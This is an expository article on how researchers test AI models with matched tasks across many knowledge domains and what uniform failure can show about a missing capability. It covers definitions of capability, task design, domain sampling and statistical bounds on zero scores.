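# Testing AI models across many knowledge domains, and what failure in all of them shows

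## What a broad task battery is for

A broad task battery is a set of tests from many fields of knowledge that researchers give an AI model to measure one ability that all the tests require. A battery for deductive reasoning might contain puzzles about chemicals, trees, tax rules and chess openings. Researchers use such batteries mainly on large language models, programs that learn to predict text from enormous collections of writing and that people use to answer questions on almost any subject. Nearly every question that tests reasoning also requires knowledge of some facts, so a wrong answer has at least two possible causes, faulty reasoning and missing knowledge.

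Suppose a model has to work out which of four unlabelled jars holds table salt, which washing soda, which powdered chalk and which sand. It is told that the powders in jars 1 and 2 dissolve in water, and that those in jars 2 and 3 fizz in vinegar. Washing soda is the only one of the four that does both, so it must be in jar 2. Salt also dissolves and chalk also fizzes, so jar 1 holds salt, jar 3 chalk and jar 4 sand. If the model answers that jar 2 holds chalk and jar 3 washing soda, it may have reasoned perfectly from the false belief that chalk dissolves and washing soda does not. It may also have known the chemistry and muddled the clues. We can't tell which from the answer alone. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists other possible causes, including accidental instability in the model's output, ambiguous wording and faults in the software that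 reads the answer, and treats a single failed item as an observation rather than a diagnosis.

One remedy is to give the model the chemistry facts it needs. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, defines "natural capability" as the probability that a model succeeds at a task without help, "intrinsic capability" as the probability when it gets the correct prerequisites, and "resilience capability" as the probability when it gets false ones. If the model solves the jar puzzle when told which powders dissolve and which fizz, missing chemistry was the likely cause of its earlier failure. If it still fails, missing chemistry explains less of the failure. But the comparison covers only the prerequisites that the researchers thought to list, and only one puzzle.

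A task battery changes the subject of a problem but keeps the reasoning the same. In one puzzle, four numbered trees are a holly, a pine, a larch and an oak, in an unknown order. Trees 1 and 2 keep their leaves through the winter, trees 2 and 3 have needles, and the model must work out which tree is which. The reasoning is the same as in the jar puzzle, but a model that knows little about chalk may know trees well. If it also fails this puzzle and similar ones in tax law and chess, ignorance of chemistry no longer explains the results.

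A *domain* is a body of knowledge, such as chemistry or tax law, that a task may require. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, describe a *task* as a particular specification of a problem, usually a mapping from inputs to outputs or actions; a *task battery* is a set of tasks that researchers design to give and interpret together. *Uniform failure* means scores no better than guessing in every domain of a battery, or near zero where guessing is impossible. The guessing level depends on the format. It is 25% on a question with four options, but about 4% on the jars, because there are 24 ways to match four powders to four jars.

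A *capability* is something a model would reliably succeed at under conditions that let it use its resources. Researchers often use a looser definition. According to *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), the field implicitly equates having a capability with doing well on some type of task, but the score then depends heavily on which samples of the task are chosen. This raises a question of *construct validity*, the degree to which a test measures the property its makers claim it measures. If an appraiser is tested only on Yuan vases, his score shows whether he can spot forged Ming vases only to the extent that the two kinds are alike.

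### Competence and performance

The definition of capability relies on a distinction Noam Chomsky drew in linguistics in the 1960s between competence, roughly what a speaker knows of a language, and performance, what the speaker produces on a given occasion. *Representation in large language models* (2025) quotes the psychologist Chaz Firestone, who described competence as "the internal rules and states that ultimately explain a given capacity". Firestone also spoke of a system's knowledge, which invites the objection that only people know things. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, avoid the word "knowledge". They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches a standard of success on a task, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

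Test performance can overstate or understate competence, as when a student passes by cheating or fails because of panic. Millière and Rathkopf complain that language model researchers apply this lesson almost entirely to good scores, doubting that these reflect competence, and take bad scores at face value. Child psychologists would not accept taking a bad score at face value. Van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agentic Large Language Models* that misunderstanding the question can be enough to make a child fail a test of whether she understands that other people can hold mistaken beliefs.

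Language models also fail in ways that resemble mishearing a question. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses the well-known trouble models had with the letters in "strawberry". A model receives text in chunks called tokens, and the word may arrive as "str", "aw" and "berry", so the model doesn't see the individual letters directly. The paper compares this to a limit of perception and infers little from it about the model's reasoning. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) measured another case in Codex, OpenAI's programming model. When the prompt contained subtle bugs, Codex tended to write worse code than it could. The gap was greater for larger models, and an instruction to write correct code narrowed it only slightly.

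Not everyone accepts that the distinction carries over to models. People struggle with sentences such as "the cheese that the mouse that the cat chased ate was stale", and more so with each added layer, which linguists put down to limited working memory. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) finds no reason to think that more time or memory would change how current models handle such sentences, and therefore no meaningful distinction like the human one. This is a fair warning against excusing models' failures as we excuse people's. Anyone who claims that a model can do a task it has failed should name a change of conditions under which it succeeds. Millière and Rathkopf point to such a change for nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen added a few examples to the prompt, to match the instruction and practice that human subjects had received, and the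 models then did as well as people or better. Adding examples is different from adding memory, but it raised the scores without changing the model.

### When a model counts as able

The term "ideal conditions" still needs defining. Harding and Sharadin, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (2024), start from the naive proposal that a model can do something if it gets one question right. They imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and prints tokens at random. It has some chance of printing any correct answer, but nobody would credit it with an ability, so success has to be reliable across many questions. It need not be reliable under all conditions, because the wording of the prompt, the way tokens are sampled and the way the text is split into tokens all change a model's score while its parameters stay the same. This suggests that a model can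 do something if there is *some* set of background conditions in which it reliably succeeds. Harding and Sharadin think most practitioners work with this notion, but they consider it too generous. A model told to output 57 whatever it is asked will answer 23 + 34 correctly without having added anything.

Their repair borrows from a long philosophical tradition on which a person can do something if she would do it were she to try. For a model, with the choice of test held fixed, it runs as follows:

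A model is able to do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, it reliably succeeds at X on the test questions where the best explanation of its output is that the output is aimed at doing X.

Harding and Sharadin call the condition after the "if" *trying*, though they insist that the choice of word doesn't matter. Trying in this sense requires no will or intention. A model is trying to add if addition predicts its outputs better than the alternatives do when someone alters the input. Under their two-part behavioural test, the output should change when the question changes in a way that matters, and stay the same when the change is irrelevant. If "what is 23 + 34" becomes "what is 24 + 34", a model that is adding gives a new answer, but it keeps the old one if the question becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34". The model instructed to say 57 fails the first part. In the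 jar puzzle, the answer should change if jars 1 and 3 fizz instead of jars 2 and 3, but not if the jars become tins. The output does not have to be correct, so a model can try and fail.

The recommended procedure is then to ask the model many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the outputs that do not count as attempts, and measure how reliably the rest succeed. On this account, a refusal is not evidence of inability. Prompting has two separate effects. Worked examples in the prompt can get the model to attempt the intended task, while a request to reason step by step raises its chance of success once it is attempting it. The procedure has two acknowledged weaknesses. If most outputs are discarded, the remainder supports very little, and a behavioural test cannot distinguish between two aims that produce the same behaviour everywhere.

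The word "some" in the definition matters when interpreting a bad score. Reliable success under one set of conditions is enough to establish an ability, so a claim of inability has to cover every possible set, and an evaluator tests only a few of them.

Beth Barnes came at the problem from a practical side in a 2021 post on the Alignment Forum, a site for research on AI safety. She wanted ways to show that a model was not doing what its user wanted *although it could*, and for that she needed a working account of "could", which she took from the Codex paper. A model is capable of a task if it has the capacity, possibly latent, to perform it, and either of two facts is enough to show this:

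- someone can get the model to perform the task through better prompts, through further training on far less data than the original training used, through surgery on the model, or through some other technique that draws on what is latent and adds nothing new;
- the model is capable of some other task that it could not solve without performing this one, as adding three-digit numbers requires adding single digits.

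A commenter objected to the second condition, arguing that an outside observer never knows which steps a model takes to reach an answer. The reply granted that some assumptions about the model's internals are needed. It defended keeping the condition because a model might use knowledge in its plans that no prompt or training could bring into its output, much as people have subconscious knowledge they cannot report.

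Barnes counts success after light retraining directly, while Harding and Sharadin regard the retrained model as a different model, whose success is indirect evidence about the original. They also have an explicit test for lucky or irrelevant successes. Barnes relies instead on the proviso that the technique adds nothing new, and participants in the discussion under her post admit that nobody has a precise criterion for that. The two accounts differ most on failure. Barnes's conditions are sufficient, but she does not claim that they are necessary, so a model that meets neither may still be capable. Harding and Sharadin's definition does allow the verdict "not able", but it requires a search through conditions that has no natural end.

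### The argument from uniform failure

We can now explain in full how to infer a missing capability from a row of bad scores.

1. Every task in the battery requires the target capability.
2. The model has the knowledge that each task needs.
3. No shared obstacle is at work, that is, no cause of failure other than the missing capability that acts in every domain.
4. The model fails in every domain.
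5. Therefore the model lacks the target capability.

If a model has the knowledge a task requires and nothing prevents it from using that knowledge, then it is working under the conditions in the definition of capability, and a capable model would have succeeded.

The tasks may not share the capability. The jars and the trees both require crossing two clues, but a tax puzzle may depend on long division and a legal one on keeping track of a forty-page contract. Failure on all four would then have several causes. The tasks might also share a different requirement from the one the battery is meant to test, in which case the battery would correctly detect a weakness but the label for it would be wrong.

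A model that reasons well but lacks the relevant knowledge fails the jar task because it has the facts about chalk wrong, and fails the tree task because it does not know that larches drop their needles. Each additional domain in which a model fails makes it harder to attribute the failures to a single gap in knowledge. The model could still have a separate gap in every domain, as one would expect of a small model with little training.

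A shared obstacle is harder to detect, because adding domains doesn't expose it. If the scoring program accepts only a bare numeral and the model writes answers like "jar 2", the model will score zero in every domain. Misunderstood instructions can have the same effect. In the *n*-back task, a standard psychology exercise, a subject sees a sequence of items and reports whether the current one matches the one *n* steps earlier. An earlier study had taken GPT-3.5's decline on the 2-back and 3-back versions as a sign of limited working memory. Hu and Lewis (2024), in *Do Language Models Understand the Cognitive Tasks Given to Them?*, ran a range of open models on these tasks and traced the poor scores at least in part to the models' failure to understand the task or keep to it. If twenty tasks in twenty domains all began with the same misunderstood instructions, the model would fail all twenty.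 Demands that a task makes beyond the ability it is meant to test are only one kind of shared obstacle.

An average score close to guessing can also hide one domain in which the model does well. If the success there is reliable and does not come from memorised answers, the model can use the capability on at least one subject, and the remaining question is why it does not do so on the others.

### Early broad suites

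Psychologists used varied tests long before language models existed. In 1904 Charles Spearman reported that pupils' marks in subjects as different as classics, mathematics and music tended to rise and fall together, and he proposed that one general ability, later called a common factor, explained the pattern. The following year Alfred Binet and Théodore Simon published a scale for identifying schoolchildren who needed extra help. It had thirty short, deliberately mixed tasks, so that no one kind of question decided the outcome. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl wrote the classic account of construct validity in 1955. Evaluators of AI models have inherited the working rules that scores on different tests of the same ability should agree, and that scores on tests of different abilities should not agree too closely.

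The early landmark test suites for language models were MMLU and BIG-bench. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues released MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) in 2020, with four-option questions in 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Harding and Sharadin note that people often use MMLU scores to predict performance on specific capabilities for which nobody has built a test. BIG-bench grew out of an open call for tasks. Barnes referred readers to it in 2021, advising them to avoid examples that are easy to find on the internet, and the version published in 2022 had 204 tasks from more than 400 contributors. Both suites were broad, but neither tested the same capability in every subject. A law question in MMLU largely tests whether the model knows the law. The tasks in BIG-bench ranged from chess problems to guessing films from strings of emoji, so a model that failed them all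 would have failed at many different things.

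## Choosing the domains and writing matched tasks

A set of tests that measures one capability across domains must cover many subjects while requiring the same kind of reasoning in each. MMLU and BIG-bench cover many subjects, but their questions require different kinds of reasoning. Test designers therefore write *matched tasks*, which have the same logical structure and difficulty but belong to different domains. They first define the capability, decide what will count as success, and list what else could produce the same scores. They then choose the domains, write one logical structure, and fill it in with content from each domain. Finally, they try out the tasks on people and models.

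Suppose some researchers want to know whether a model can apply a general rule that has an exception, and an exception to the exception. An everyday example is a shop that accepts returns within 30 days, except for sale goods, unless they are faulty. The researchers plan to write 20 items in each of 12 domains, 240 in all.

### Defining the capability

"Reasoning" would be far too broad a name for what this battery measures. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from leading conferences. About 78% defined what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were of concepts that experts define in conflicting ways. Where no agreed definition exists, the review recommends also stating what the capability is *not*; for instance, repeating a memorised answer is not reasoning.

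For the exceptions battery, the researchers can define the capability narrowly as applying three given rules to a list of cases and identifying the ones the rules pick out. The model succeeds on an item only if it names all of those cases and no others. Since a capability means reliable success, the researchers also need a threshold, such as 80% of items, and they should write it down before they see any results.

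Next they list what the capability must not be confused with, such as knowing which trees are conifers, keeping track of a long list, or writing answers in the required form. About a fifth of the benchmarks in the review required structured answers in formats such as JSON, which some models have trouble producing. GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, also requires more than one skill. Its makers attribute the difficulty to both reading comprehension and logical reasoning, but the problems also need arithmetic, so they gave their model a calculator. Bean and colleagues would rather let the model answer with an unevaluated expression, such as 23 × 7, and have the scoring program calculate it.

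*ECBD* (2024) is a framework for designing benchmarks. For each item, the benchmark's makers describe which capabilities it is meant to measure, justify how it draws out evidence of them, and support that claim, often with input from outside experts.

Elements of World Knowledge (EWoK), a framework from 2024, ties each test item closely to a concept. The concepts come from several domains, such as helping and hindering from social interaction, or left and right from spatial relations. A model has to match a target sentence to the context that makes it plausible, and both contexts and targets come in pairs that differ only minimally. For example, Tom might hold a door open for Mara while she carries a box in one context, and hold it shut in the other. The targets would be "Tom is helping Mara" and "Tom is hindering Mara". A model that always picks "helping" because it is the more common word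 would get the first context right and the second wrong.

EWoK tests knowledge of the concepts themselves, whereas the exceptions battery is meant to keep knowledge from determining the score. But the battery can use the same method, in which the writer changes one detail that should change the answer and leaves the rest alone. Harding and Sharadin's test of whether a model is trying to do a task works in much the same way.

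### Choosing the domains

The quickest way to choose domains is to take those that already have questions. Medicine, law and school science all have exams that anyone can download. Bean and colleagues call this convenience sampling, and found that 12% of benchmarks relied on it entirely for their items and another 27% in part. But these questions were written for another purpose, which can limit what they test. AIME, an American mathematics competition, bans calculators, so its setters choose numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, and a model's score on it would not predict how well the model handles larger numbers. Choosing domains by convenience creates a similar bias, towards subjects that have exams.

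To sample domains at random, researchers need a list to draw from, such as the Dewey Decimal Classification, which libraries use to shelve books. It divides knowledge into ten main classes, from computing to history, and each class into a hundred numbered sections. If the researchers draw 12 sections at random, they cannot favour subjects in which they expect the model to fail. A random draw also supports statistical claims about the whole list. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger population of possible questions, and the usual formulas for error bars depend on that assumption. Only 17% of the benchmarks in the review used any random sampling. But small random samples tend to cover a list unevenly. Twelve sections drawn this way would, on average, leave nearly three of the ten main classes unrepresented.

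Taking at least one domain from every class in the taxonomy avoids these gaps. But the researchers still choose which domain to take from each class, and may again favor convenient ones. They also inherit the taxonomy's proportions. Dewey, for example, gives religion a whole class but puts medicine, farming and cookery together in another. A sensible compromise is to draw domains at random within each class, which statisticians call stratified sampling.

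For the exceptions battery, suppose the draw produces computing, philosophy, religious festivals, tax law, grammar, botany, medicine, cooking, musical instruments, chess, Shakespeare's plays and geography. If the rules don't fit a domain naturally, the researchers draw another from the same class and record the swap.

Ten branches of science would make a less varied battery than their names suggest. Physics, chemistry, astronomy, geology, botany and zoology all belong to one of Dewey's ten classes, and people write about them in similar textbooks and papers, with the same units and mathematics and similar exam questions. A model that misreads exponents, or has seen little technical prose, could do badly in most of them for that reason alone. The number of fields in a battery can therefore overstate how many explanations it has ruled out. It is better to vary the possible causes of failure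 by including scholarly and everyday subjects, subjects with and without numbers, and subjects that people write about in different kinds of text.

### Writing the skeleton and filling it in

The logical skeleton of the exceptions battery has three rules:

1. Every A gets a tag.
2. An A that is also B gets no tag.
3. An A that is both B and C gets a tag after all.

So an A gets a tag if it is not B, or if it is C. Here is one item in botany:

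> The gardeners of a park tag every tree except conifers, but they do tag conifers that drop all their needles for the winter. The park has a Scots pine, an oak, a larch, a holly, a Norway spruce and a dawn redwood. Which of these trees get a tag?

The same item about musical instruments reads:

> The caretakers of a music school put a numbered tag on every instrument except woodwinds. However, woodwinds with metal bodies do get a tag. The school has a clarinet, a trumpet, a saxophone, a cello, a bassoon and a concert flute. Which of these instruments get a tag?

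The answers are the oak, larch, holly and dawn redwood, and the trumpet, saxophone, cello and concert flute. In each list, two cases fall under the general rule only, two fall under the exception, and two fall under the exception to the exception. The rules are invented, so the model cannot have read the answers. But it still needs some knowledge to sort the cases, unless the researchers write a version that supplies the facts.

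The holly and the cello each block a shortcut that would let a model answer correctly without using the rules. If the park had a beech instead of the holly, a model could list every tree that is bare in January and be right. The holly is evergreen, so that shortcut gives the wrong answer. In the music item, the cello stops a model from being right by just listing the metal instruments.

A subtler remaining flaw is that a false belief can lead a model to the right answer. Many people think the saxophone is a brass instrument. A model that believed this of both the saxophone and the flute would tag them under the general rule and get the whole item right without using rule 3. The same happens in botany if a model doesn't realise that larches and dawn redwoods are conifers.

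The other 19 items in each domain use the same structure with different categories, and vary the order of the rules and the wording of the question. Some ask which cases do *not* get a tag. Item 7 in botany has the same form as item 7 in music, so a difference in performance between the two domains can't come from the form.

A program can do part of this work, though fitting a problem's structure to a particular domain still takes someone who knows that domain. *ReCogLab* (Liu, Prior and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that writes problems about relations between people or objects, such as who is friends with whom or which of several things is heavier. The program starts from a graph, a set of points joined by links, and turns it into sentences. The researchers set the number of points, the order of the sentences and the amount of filler text, and they can produce a fresh set of problems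 by changing the random seed. To check that fresh sets were equally hard, they generated 30 sets of 200 problems for each of eight settings of the friendship task. Three models scored about the same from one set to the next, so fresh problems can replace items that have leaked onto the internet.

### Easy items and pilots

If a model fails all 240 items, the battery may be too hard. Psychologists call this a *floor effect*, in which scores bunch at the bottom of the scale and no longer show differences in ability.

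Scoring only complete answers makes this more likely, because a model has to get every step right. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the arithmetic for a problem with five independent steps. A model that gets each step right 30% of the time solves the whole problem about once in 400 attempts. If better training raises the rate for each step to 70%, it solves the problem about once in six attempts. The first model appears unable to do the task, although it has some ability at every step. In the tag items, the researchers can record how many of the six cases the model sorts correctly as well as whether the whole list is right.

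Testers should also add easy items to every domain, with the same six cases and the same form of answer, and score them separately from the 240. In the easiest version, the gardeners tag only the conifers. In a slightly harder one, they tag every tree except the conifers. A model that gets nearly all of these right in all 12 domains but scores zero on the full items has evidently understood the question, answered in a readable form and recognised the conifers. Its trouble therefore starts when the second exception is added. A model that doesn't know larches are conifers will also fail the easiest version, but one that thinks larches keep their needles can still pass it. If a model fails the easy items, its zeros on the full ones are weak evidence about how it handles exceptions.

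The researchers then try the battery on people. Specialists check the facts. For example, the music item may need to say what the instruments are made of, because some clarinets are metal and some concert flutes are wooden. Other volunteers do the tasks with the facts in front of them, so the researchers can check whether the items match. If the volunteers take twice as long on the tree version as on the instrument version, or make many more mistakes, the two versions have the same structure but differ in difficulty.

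Researchers run pilots on models for a different purpose, to check the prompt and the scoring program, either of which may work for one model and fail for another. Liu and colleagues used 50 trial problems to choose the best prompt and answer-reading program, then tested the models on 250 to 1,000 others. Separating the trial problems from the test matters because if researchers keep only the items that their target model fails in the pilot, it will fail the finished battery too, and the result will reflect their selection. They can use other models to judge an item's difficulty, or use the target model to find faults in the wording, as long as they don't drop items because the target model got them right.

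### How much 240 zeros prove

Suppose the items are sound and the model gets none of the 240 right. Its true success rate could still be a little above zero. If the items are independent and the true rate is *p*, the chance of 240 failures is (1 − *p*)²⁴⁰. That chance is 5% when *p* is about 1.25%, and smaller when *p* is higher, so the 95% upper bound on the true rate is about 1.25%.

The *rule of three* says that after no successes in *n* independent trials, the 95% upper bound is about 3/*n*. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication and might conclude that it never happens. They restricted the rule to samples of more than 30. Researchers who want 99% confidence can replace the 3 with 4.6,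 which raises the bound for 240 items to about 1.9%.

If a model fails a single problem in 128 separate attempts, Wang and colleagues use the rule to put its true success rate on that problem below about 2.3%, and they treat the problem as effectively out of the model's reach. Their bound applies only to that problem, whereas the battery's covers the whole population of similar problems. As Miller warns, running the same 240 items ten times would not be equivalent to testing 2,400 items, because several answers to one question are not independent draws.

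Items from the same domain are not quite independent either. A model that gets one botany item right probably has a better than average chance on the next. Statisticians measure this with the *intraclass correlation*, the share of the total variation in scores that lies between groups. It is 0 if a model's results within a domain have no more in common than results from different domains, and 1 if the items in a domain all stand or fall together. The *design effect* is the factor by which the grouping multiplies the variance of the average score. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) gives the formula for groups of equal size, which goes back to the survey statistician Leslie Kish:

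design effect = 1 + (items per group − 1) × intraclass correlation

With 20 items per domain and a correlation of 0.2, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The 240 items therefore carry about as much information as 240 / 4.8 = 50 independent ones, which raises the upper bound from 1.25% to about 6%.

If the correlation is 1, the design effect is 20 and the effective sample is 12, one for each domain. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices*, an old survey of diabetes patients, makes the same point about clinics. If all the patients in a clinic were identical, there would be no reason to measure more than one. Twelve is too few for the rule of three, but the exact formula gives a bound of about 22%. The model might do well in a fifth of all domains, and the 12 tested might have missed every one of them.

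A correlation of 0.2 is realistic. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of when language models that cite sources name individual people, each prompt had 20 answers and the correlation within prompts was 0.258. The resulting design effect of 5.9 reduced 2,400 answers to an effective sample of 407. Miller found that the effect of grouping varied widely across three well-known tests. Allowing for groups made the standard error, the usual measure of uncertainty in an average, about three times as large on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage of text, but only 10% larger on RACE-H, another reading test. The design effect is the square of this ratio, a little over 9 for DROP and about 1.2 for RACE-H.

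The third test was MGSM, which contains 250 school mathematics questions, each in several languages. The versions of a question are matched tasks, and accounting for the link between them nearly doubled the standard error. The exceptions battery also has matched tasks. Item 7, for example, has a version in all 12 domains, and if its wording is confusing in one, it may be confusing in all of them. Correcting for domains alone could therefore leave the bound too low. Matching helps when the researchers compare botany with music, since quirks of wording affect both.

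How the 240 items are divided makes a large difference. The values in the table come from the exact formula, on the assumption that the only correlation is within domains.

| Domains × items in each | Effective sample if the correlation is 0.2 | Upper bound if the correlation is 0.2 | Upper bound if the correlation is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 × 20 | 50 | 6% | 22% |
| 24 × 10 | 86 | 3.4% | 12% |
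| 60 × 4 | 150 | 2.0% | 5% |
| 240 × 1 | 240 | 1.2% | 1.2% |

More domains with fewer items in each would give a tighter bound. But four items are too few to show whether a model has done well in a particular domain, and each new domain needs its own specialist. The formula also shows that ten branches of science would give less information than two unrelated domains if a model's results in those branches correlated at 0.5.

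The correlation is the variation between domains divided by the total variation, so when every score is zero it becomes zero divided by zero and can't be estimated. The results would look the same whether the model failed 240 separate times or only 12, once per domain. An estimate has to come from pilots, from easier items, or from other models that get some of the items right, and even then it may not carry over to a model whose success rate is close to zero. Twelve domains are also few to estimate it from. According to *GYROval* (2026), a paper on the cultural values of language models, the standard corrections understate the uncertainty when there are few groups, and the usual minimum is about 50. With 11 to 20 groups, a test that is supposed to raise a false alarm 5% of the time does so 8% to 12% of the time. It is safest to report the bound for several plausible correlations.

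Putting an effective sample size into a formula for independent trials is an approximation. NCHS, the American health statistics agency, uses a refined version of this method for its survey percentages and reports that it works well for percentages near zero and is generally conservative.

How much this matters depends on the claim. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a safety test proves when it finds no harmful outputs. The rarer harmful outputs are expected to be, the less their absence proves. If the harm rate is either 1% or 0.5%, 138 prompts without a harmful output are enough to halve the odds of the higher rate. If it is either 0.1% or 0.05%, even 520 such prompts reduce those odds by less than a quarter.

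The exceptions battery can rely on much looser bounds, because a capable model should succeed often. A model that could handle 80% of domains would fail in all 12 randomly chosen ones about four times in a billion. So even the pessimistic bound of 22% is enough to reject the claim that the model succeeds reliably across domains under the test's conditions. The researchers need the tighter bounds only to claim that the model almost never succeeds, or that it would succeed in hardly any domains. But all of these bounds apply to one model with one prompt, one scoring rule and one way of sampling answers.

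### Allowing for guesses

The researchers could also offer four possible answers to each item, with each wrong answer matching a particular mistake. For the trees, one wrong answer might list all six, which a model would get by applying only the general rule. Another might list the oak and the holly, which it would get by stopping at the first exception. The third might list the oak, larch and dawn redwood, the trees that are bare in winter. This format also makes answers easier to read, but it lets a model get some items right without understanding them.

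Guessing gives 25% on average. Miller's formula for the standard error of a proportion, the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, gives 2.8 percentage points for *p* = 0.25 and *n* = 240. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a 95% range of about 5.5 points either way, or between 47 and 73 correct answers. The design effect doesn't apply here, because random guesses within one domain are no more related to one another than to guesses in other domains. A model that always picks the first option also behaves like a guesser, provided the researchers put the right answers in random positions.

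A score inside this range does not prove that the model is only guessing. A model that could solve one item in 20 and guessed the rest would average just under 29%, which is well within the range. Scores for single domains are noisier. A model that guesses on all 20 items in a domain has about a 4% chance of getting nine or more right, a score of at least 45%. With 12 domains, it would score that high in at least one of them in about four batteries out of ten. If a model does so in cookery, for example, the researchers should test it on 20 new cookery items before concluding that it can apply exceptions there.

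Scores can also fall well below the guessing level. A model that always stops at the first exception will choose the oak and the holly, and their counterparts in the other domains, and score zero, while random guessing would score 25%. Guessing correctly is much harder when the model has to write its own list. Six trees make 64 possible lists, so random lists would be right about four times in 240, and all 240 would be wrong only about 2% of the time. A score of zero is therefore more likely to come from a consistent mistake than from random answers, and the researchers can look for that mistake in the lists the model wrote.

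## Keeping domain knowledge from deciding the score

A model can't apply the gardeners' tagging rules unless it knows that a larch is a conifer. To keep gaps in knowledge from deciding the score, researchers can spread the items over many domains so that the gaps average out, invent the subject matter along with the rules, put the facts in the prompt, or ask about the facts in separate questions.

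### Averaging over domains

The exceptions battery, with its 12 domains, already uses breadth. Suppose a model has all the facts it needs for a share *k* of the items, solves a share *r* of those, and fails the rest. Then

score = *k* × *r*

A model with wide knowledge and middling reasoning (*k* = 0.9, *r* = 0.7) and a model with patchier knowledge and better reasoning (*k* = 0.7, *r* = 0.9) both score 63%. Adding domains makes the score steadier, because an unlucky result in one subject counts for less. But the score is still the product of *k* and *r*, and nobody can recover either from the total alone.

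Small gaps in knowledge also compound within an item. If a model has an independent 80% chance of knowing how to sort each of an item's six cases, it will know how to sort all six in only 0.8⁶, or 26%, of items. If the chance is 50%, that falls below 2%. The model will still get some items right without all the facts, as does a model that thinks the saxophone is a brass instrument. But a model with perfect reasoning and mediocre knowledge could do very badly in all 12 domains.

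Testing a model in many domains helps rule out bad luck as the reason it fails. If a model had a 30% chance of lacking the facts in any one domain, and the gaps were independent, it would lack them in all 12 domains about once in two million test batteries. A small model with little training would not have independent gaps, though.

### Inventing the subject matter

A more radical remedy is to base tasks on rules that models are unlikely to have seen. For *KOR-Bench*, Ma, Du and colleagues (2024) wrote 125 rules with ten questions each, and modified the rules so that they would not appear in common training text. KOR stands for "knowledge-orthogonal reasoning", where "orthogonal" means roughly "independent". An operation question might define *a* ◇ *b* as 3*a* − *b* and ask for 5 ◇ 2. The cipher questions use little-known encryption methods with altered substitution tables, and the counterfactual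 questions are set in the worlds of films, games and cartoons, where the right answer differs from the real-life one.

| Category (25 rules each) | What is new | Average length of a rule, in characters | GPT-4o | o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | mathematical symbols | 51 | 86.0% | 88.8% |
| Logic | logical rules and concepts | 1,549 | 52.4% | 63.2% |
| Cipher | steps for encrypting and decrypting | 2,437 | 42.8% | 82.8% |
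| Puzzle | constraints for word, number and grid puzzles | 473 | 16.8% | 36.8% |
| Counterfactual | the facts of a fictional world | 4,573 | 92.0% | 92.8% |

These scores are now out of date, and newer models were quickly surpassing them even in 2024. The version of o1-preview in the table is only four months newer than the version of GPT-4o, but it scored nearly twice as high on ciphers. It was one of the early models that work through a problem at length before answering. By September, it was clear that GPT-4o's 43% on ciphers was not the limit of what language models could do with an unfamiliar procedure.

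Removing the need for knowledge entirely is hard. Some of the operation rules involve calculus, complex numbers or matrices, so a model that never learned to differentiate will fail the calculus ones however carefully it reads the definitions. Across models, scores on KOR-Bench also correlate especially strongly with scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that Ma and colleagues themselves class as knowledge-dependent. This may only be because better-trained models improve at both, but it gives no assurance that the new rules keep knowledge from affecting the scores.

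### The knowledge impact factor

An appendix to KOR-Bench defines knowledge orthogonality formally, and Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *KORGym*, adopt the same definition for a platform of 51 games. Let *K* be the domain knowledge a model acquired in pretraining, leaving out common sense, and let *R* be the rules that the task states. P(Q → A | …) is the strength of the belief that A is a valid answer to question Q, given whatever follows the bar. A task is knowledge-orthogonal if its rules are self-contained and independent of *K*, if *K* plays no central part in the reasoning, and if

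P(Q → A | R, K) ≈ P(Q → A | R) ≫ P(Q → A | K)

In words, the rules lead to the answer about equally well with or without the knowledge, and the knowledge alone gets nowhere near it. The *knowledge impact factor* measures how much the knowledge helps or hinders:

β = [P(Q → A | R, K) − P(Q → A | R)] / P(Q → A | R)

If the rules alone would support the right answer with strength 0.9, and interference from *K* lowers this to 0.72, then β is −0.2. By definition, β can range from just above −1, where knowledge has almost eliminated the reasoning, to slightly above zero, where it helps a little.

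One weakness of the definition is that nobody can remove a model's pretraining to see what it would do with the rules alone. The definition is also inconsistent, because it allows β to fall almost to −1 but requires the first two probabilities to be about equal, which keeps β near zero. A task on which real-world beliefs seriously hurt a model's performance therefore satisfies one part of the definition and violates another.

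The counterfactual questions do allow a rough estimate of β, because Ma and colleagues counted how often each model gave the answer that would be right in real life. GPT-4o did so on 4.8% of the questions and answered 92.0% correctly. If it would have answered all of that 4.8% correctly without its real-world knowledge, it would have scored 96.8% from the rules alone, and β is (92.0 − 96.8) / 96.8, or about −0.05. One small model that wasn't trained to follow instructions gave the real-life answer on 36.8% of the questions and the correct one on 35.6%, which puts β near −0.5. Both estimates probably overstate the harm from real-world knowledge, since a model that guesses will sometimes pick the real-life option by accident.

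KORGym's games fit the definition less well. Shi and colleagues chose games because pretraining text rarely contains their scenarios, but the collection includes Sudoku, Wordle, Minesweeper, 2048 and the Tower of Hanoi. People have written a lot about all of these, including how to win. The platform can generate new starting positions, which prevents a model from reciting a memorised solution but not from using a memorised strategy.

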